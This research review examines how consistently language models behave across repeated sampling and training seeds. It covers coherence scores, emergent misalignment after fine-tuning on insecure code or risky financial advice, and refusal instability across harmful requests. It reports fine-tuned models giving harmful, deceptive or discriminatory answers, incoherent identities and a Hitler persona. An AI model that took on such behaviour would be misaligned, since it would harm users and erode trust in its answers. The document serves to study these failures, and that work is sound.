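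To see chance at work, a tester has to ask the same question repeatedly. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, did this 20 times for each of 175 questions, including whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They chose questions with a clear meaning and an answer that should matter, so that ambiguity or indifference would be a poor excuse for contradictions. Another language model sorted the 20 answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the groups,

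H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. It is zero if all the answers are compatible and 0.69 if they split evenly between two positions.

Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.89, which is higher than if its answers had split evenly between two positions on every question. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible identities. The prompt was the same each time, as when a mouse is run through the same maze again, so the question can't explain the variation.

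However, not all the contradictions were between harmful and harmless answers, and some may reflect lost ability. The insecure-code model's accuracy on a school mathematics test fell from 94% to 78%. But a model that had learned to answer as Hitler was also inconsistent, even though its mathematical ability had not declined. Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who the model was, which fits a loose association better than a stable persona. Mixing harmless data into the training of two other models, which had learned politically slanted economics, restored their consistency.

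### Does the seed change misalignment?

There is less evidence about retraining. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and trained matching versions on secure code. They sampled three completions for each of 240 prompts and scored each one from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure-code versions scored for the five models where the gap was statistically significant on at least one seed.

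| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | second only |

The paper calls the first two models consistent and the other three inconsistent. Yet the two seeds differed most for DeepSeek-V3.1, which counts as consistent because both its gaps were large. A model whose typical gap is close to the threshold for significance can show a significant gap with one seed but not the other, even if its runs differ little. Two runs per model show roughly how much results can vary, but not whether they form groups. The seeds also differed in timing. With one seed, Qwen3-235B showed no significant gap up to step 24 of about 40, but with the other this held only up to step 12.

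Zhang and colleagues trained one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping that some runs would learn the narrow task equally well but behave better elsewhere. A few runs seemed to, but their advantage shrank as the number of evaluation samples grew, as it would if most of the advantage were sampling error. The researchers did not vary the random seed, so they could have missed a rare well-behaved run.

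*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison but is the least informative here, because each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. The study fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and sampled ten answers to each free-form prompt. Models with the same overall rate of harmful answers could differ in which harms they produced, such as deception or discrimination. The paper argues that using the same seed for each harmful model and its harmless control rules out training randomness as a cause of differences between them. That claim is too strong, because the same seed doesn't produce the same random effects on different data, and Feng and colleagues saw large differences even with a fixed seed and identical data. Supervised fine-tuning may be less sensitive to randomness than reinforcement learning, since the model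 doesn't train on its own answers, but confirming this would take repeated runs.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and that a small number of well-behaved examples could remove it. Two laboratories using nominally the same recipe might therefore get different rates of misalignment because of small differences in their data rather than their random seeds.

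### Refusals under repeated sampling

Refusal decisions show most clearly how an average can hide consistent choices. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model responded to every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. The seeds controlled word sampling, not training, so the study measures only variation within a model.

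A judge model sorted the 20 answers to each request into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model tested, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one kind of answer.

Llama 3.1 8B, which was examined most closely and with a different judge, refused in 83.1% of all its answers. If each answer had been an independent draw with that probability, only about 2.5% of requests (0.831²⁰) would have been refused all 20 times. But 68% of requests got the same decision every time, so most of the variation came from differences between requests rather than from the model deciding differently on the same request.

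The unstable requests clustered by topic. Larsen calls a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agree. 89% of requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The model seems to have answered consistently when the harm was obvious and closer to randomly when it was debatable.

Raising the temperature made decisions less consistent, as the standard model of choice predicts. On average across the four models, the share of requests with mixed decisions over five samples rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Rounding differences on the graphics processor changed the text even at temperature 0, where the model always takes its most probable word and should give the same answer every time. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of requests.

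Some apparent changes in behaviour came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, and the judge labelled those answers inconsistently for 9 of those requests. For Llama, this happened in 1 of 643 cases. Using three categories also inflates the count of mixed requests, because the difference between a refusal and a partial answer may be slight. Merging partial answers with refusals lowered the average share of mixed requests from 24.9% to 11.4%.

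Larsen tested one trained copy of each model. If the developers retrained Llama with a new seed, it might refuse 83% of the time again but comply with different requests. Researchers would have to compare the two versions request by request to see this, because their refusal rates would be the same.
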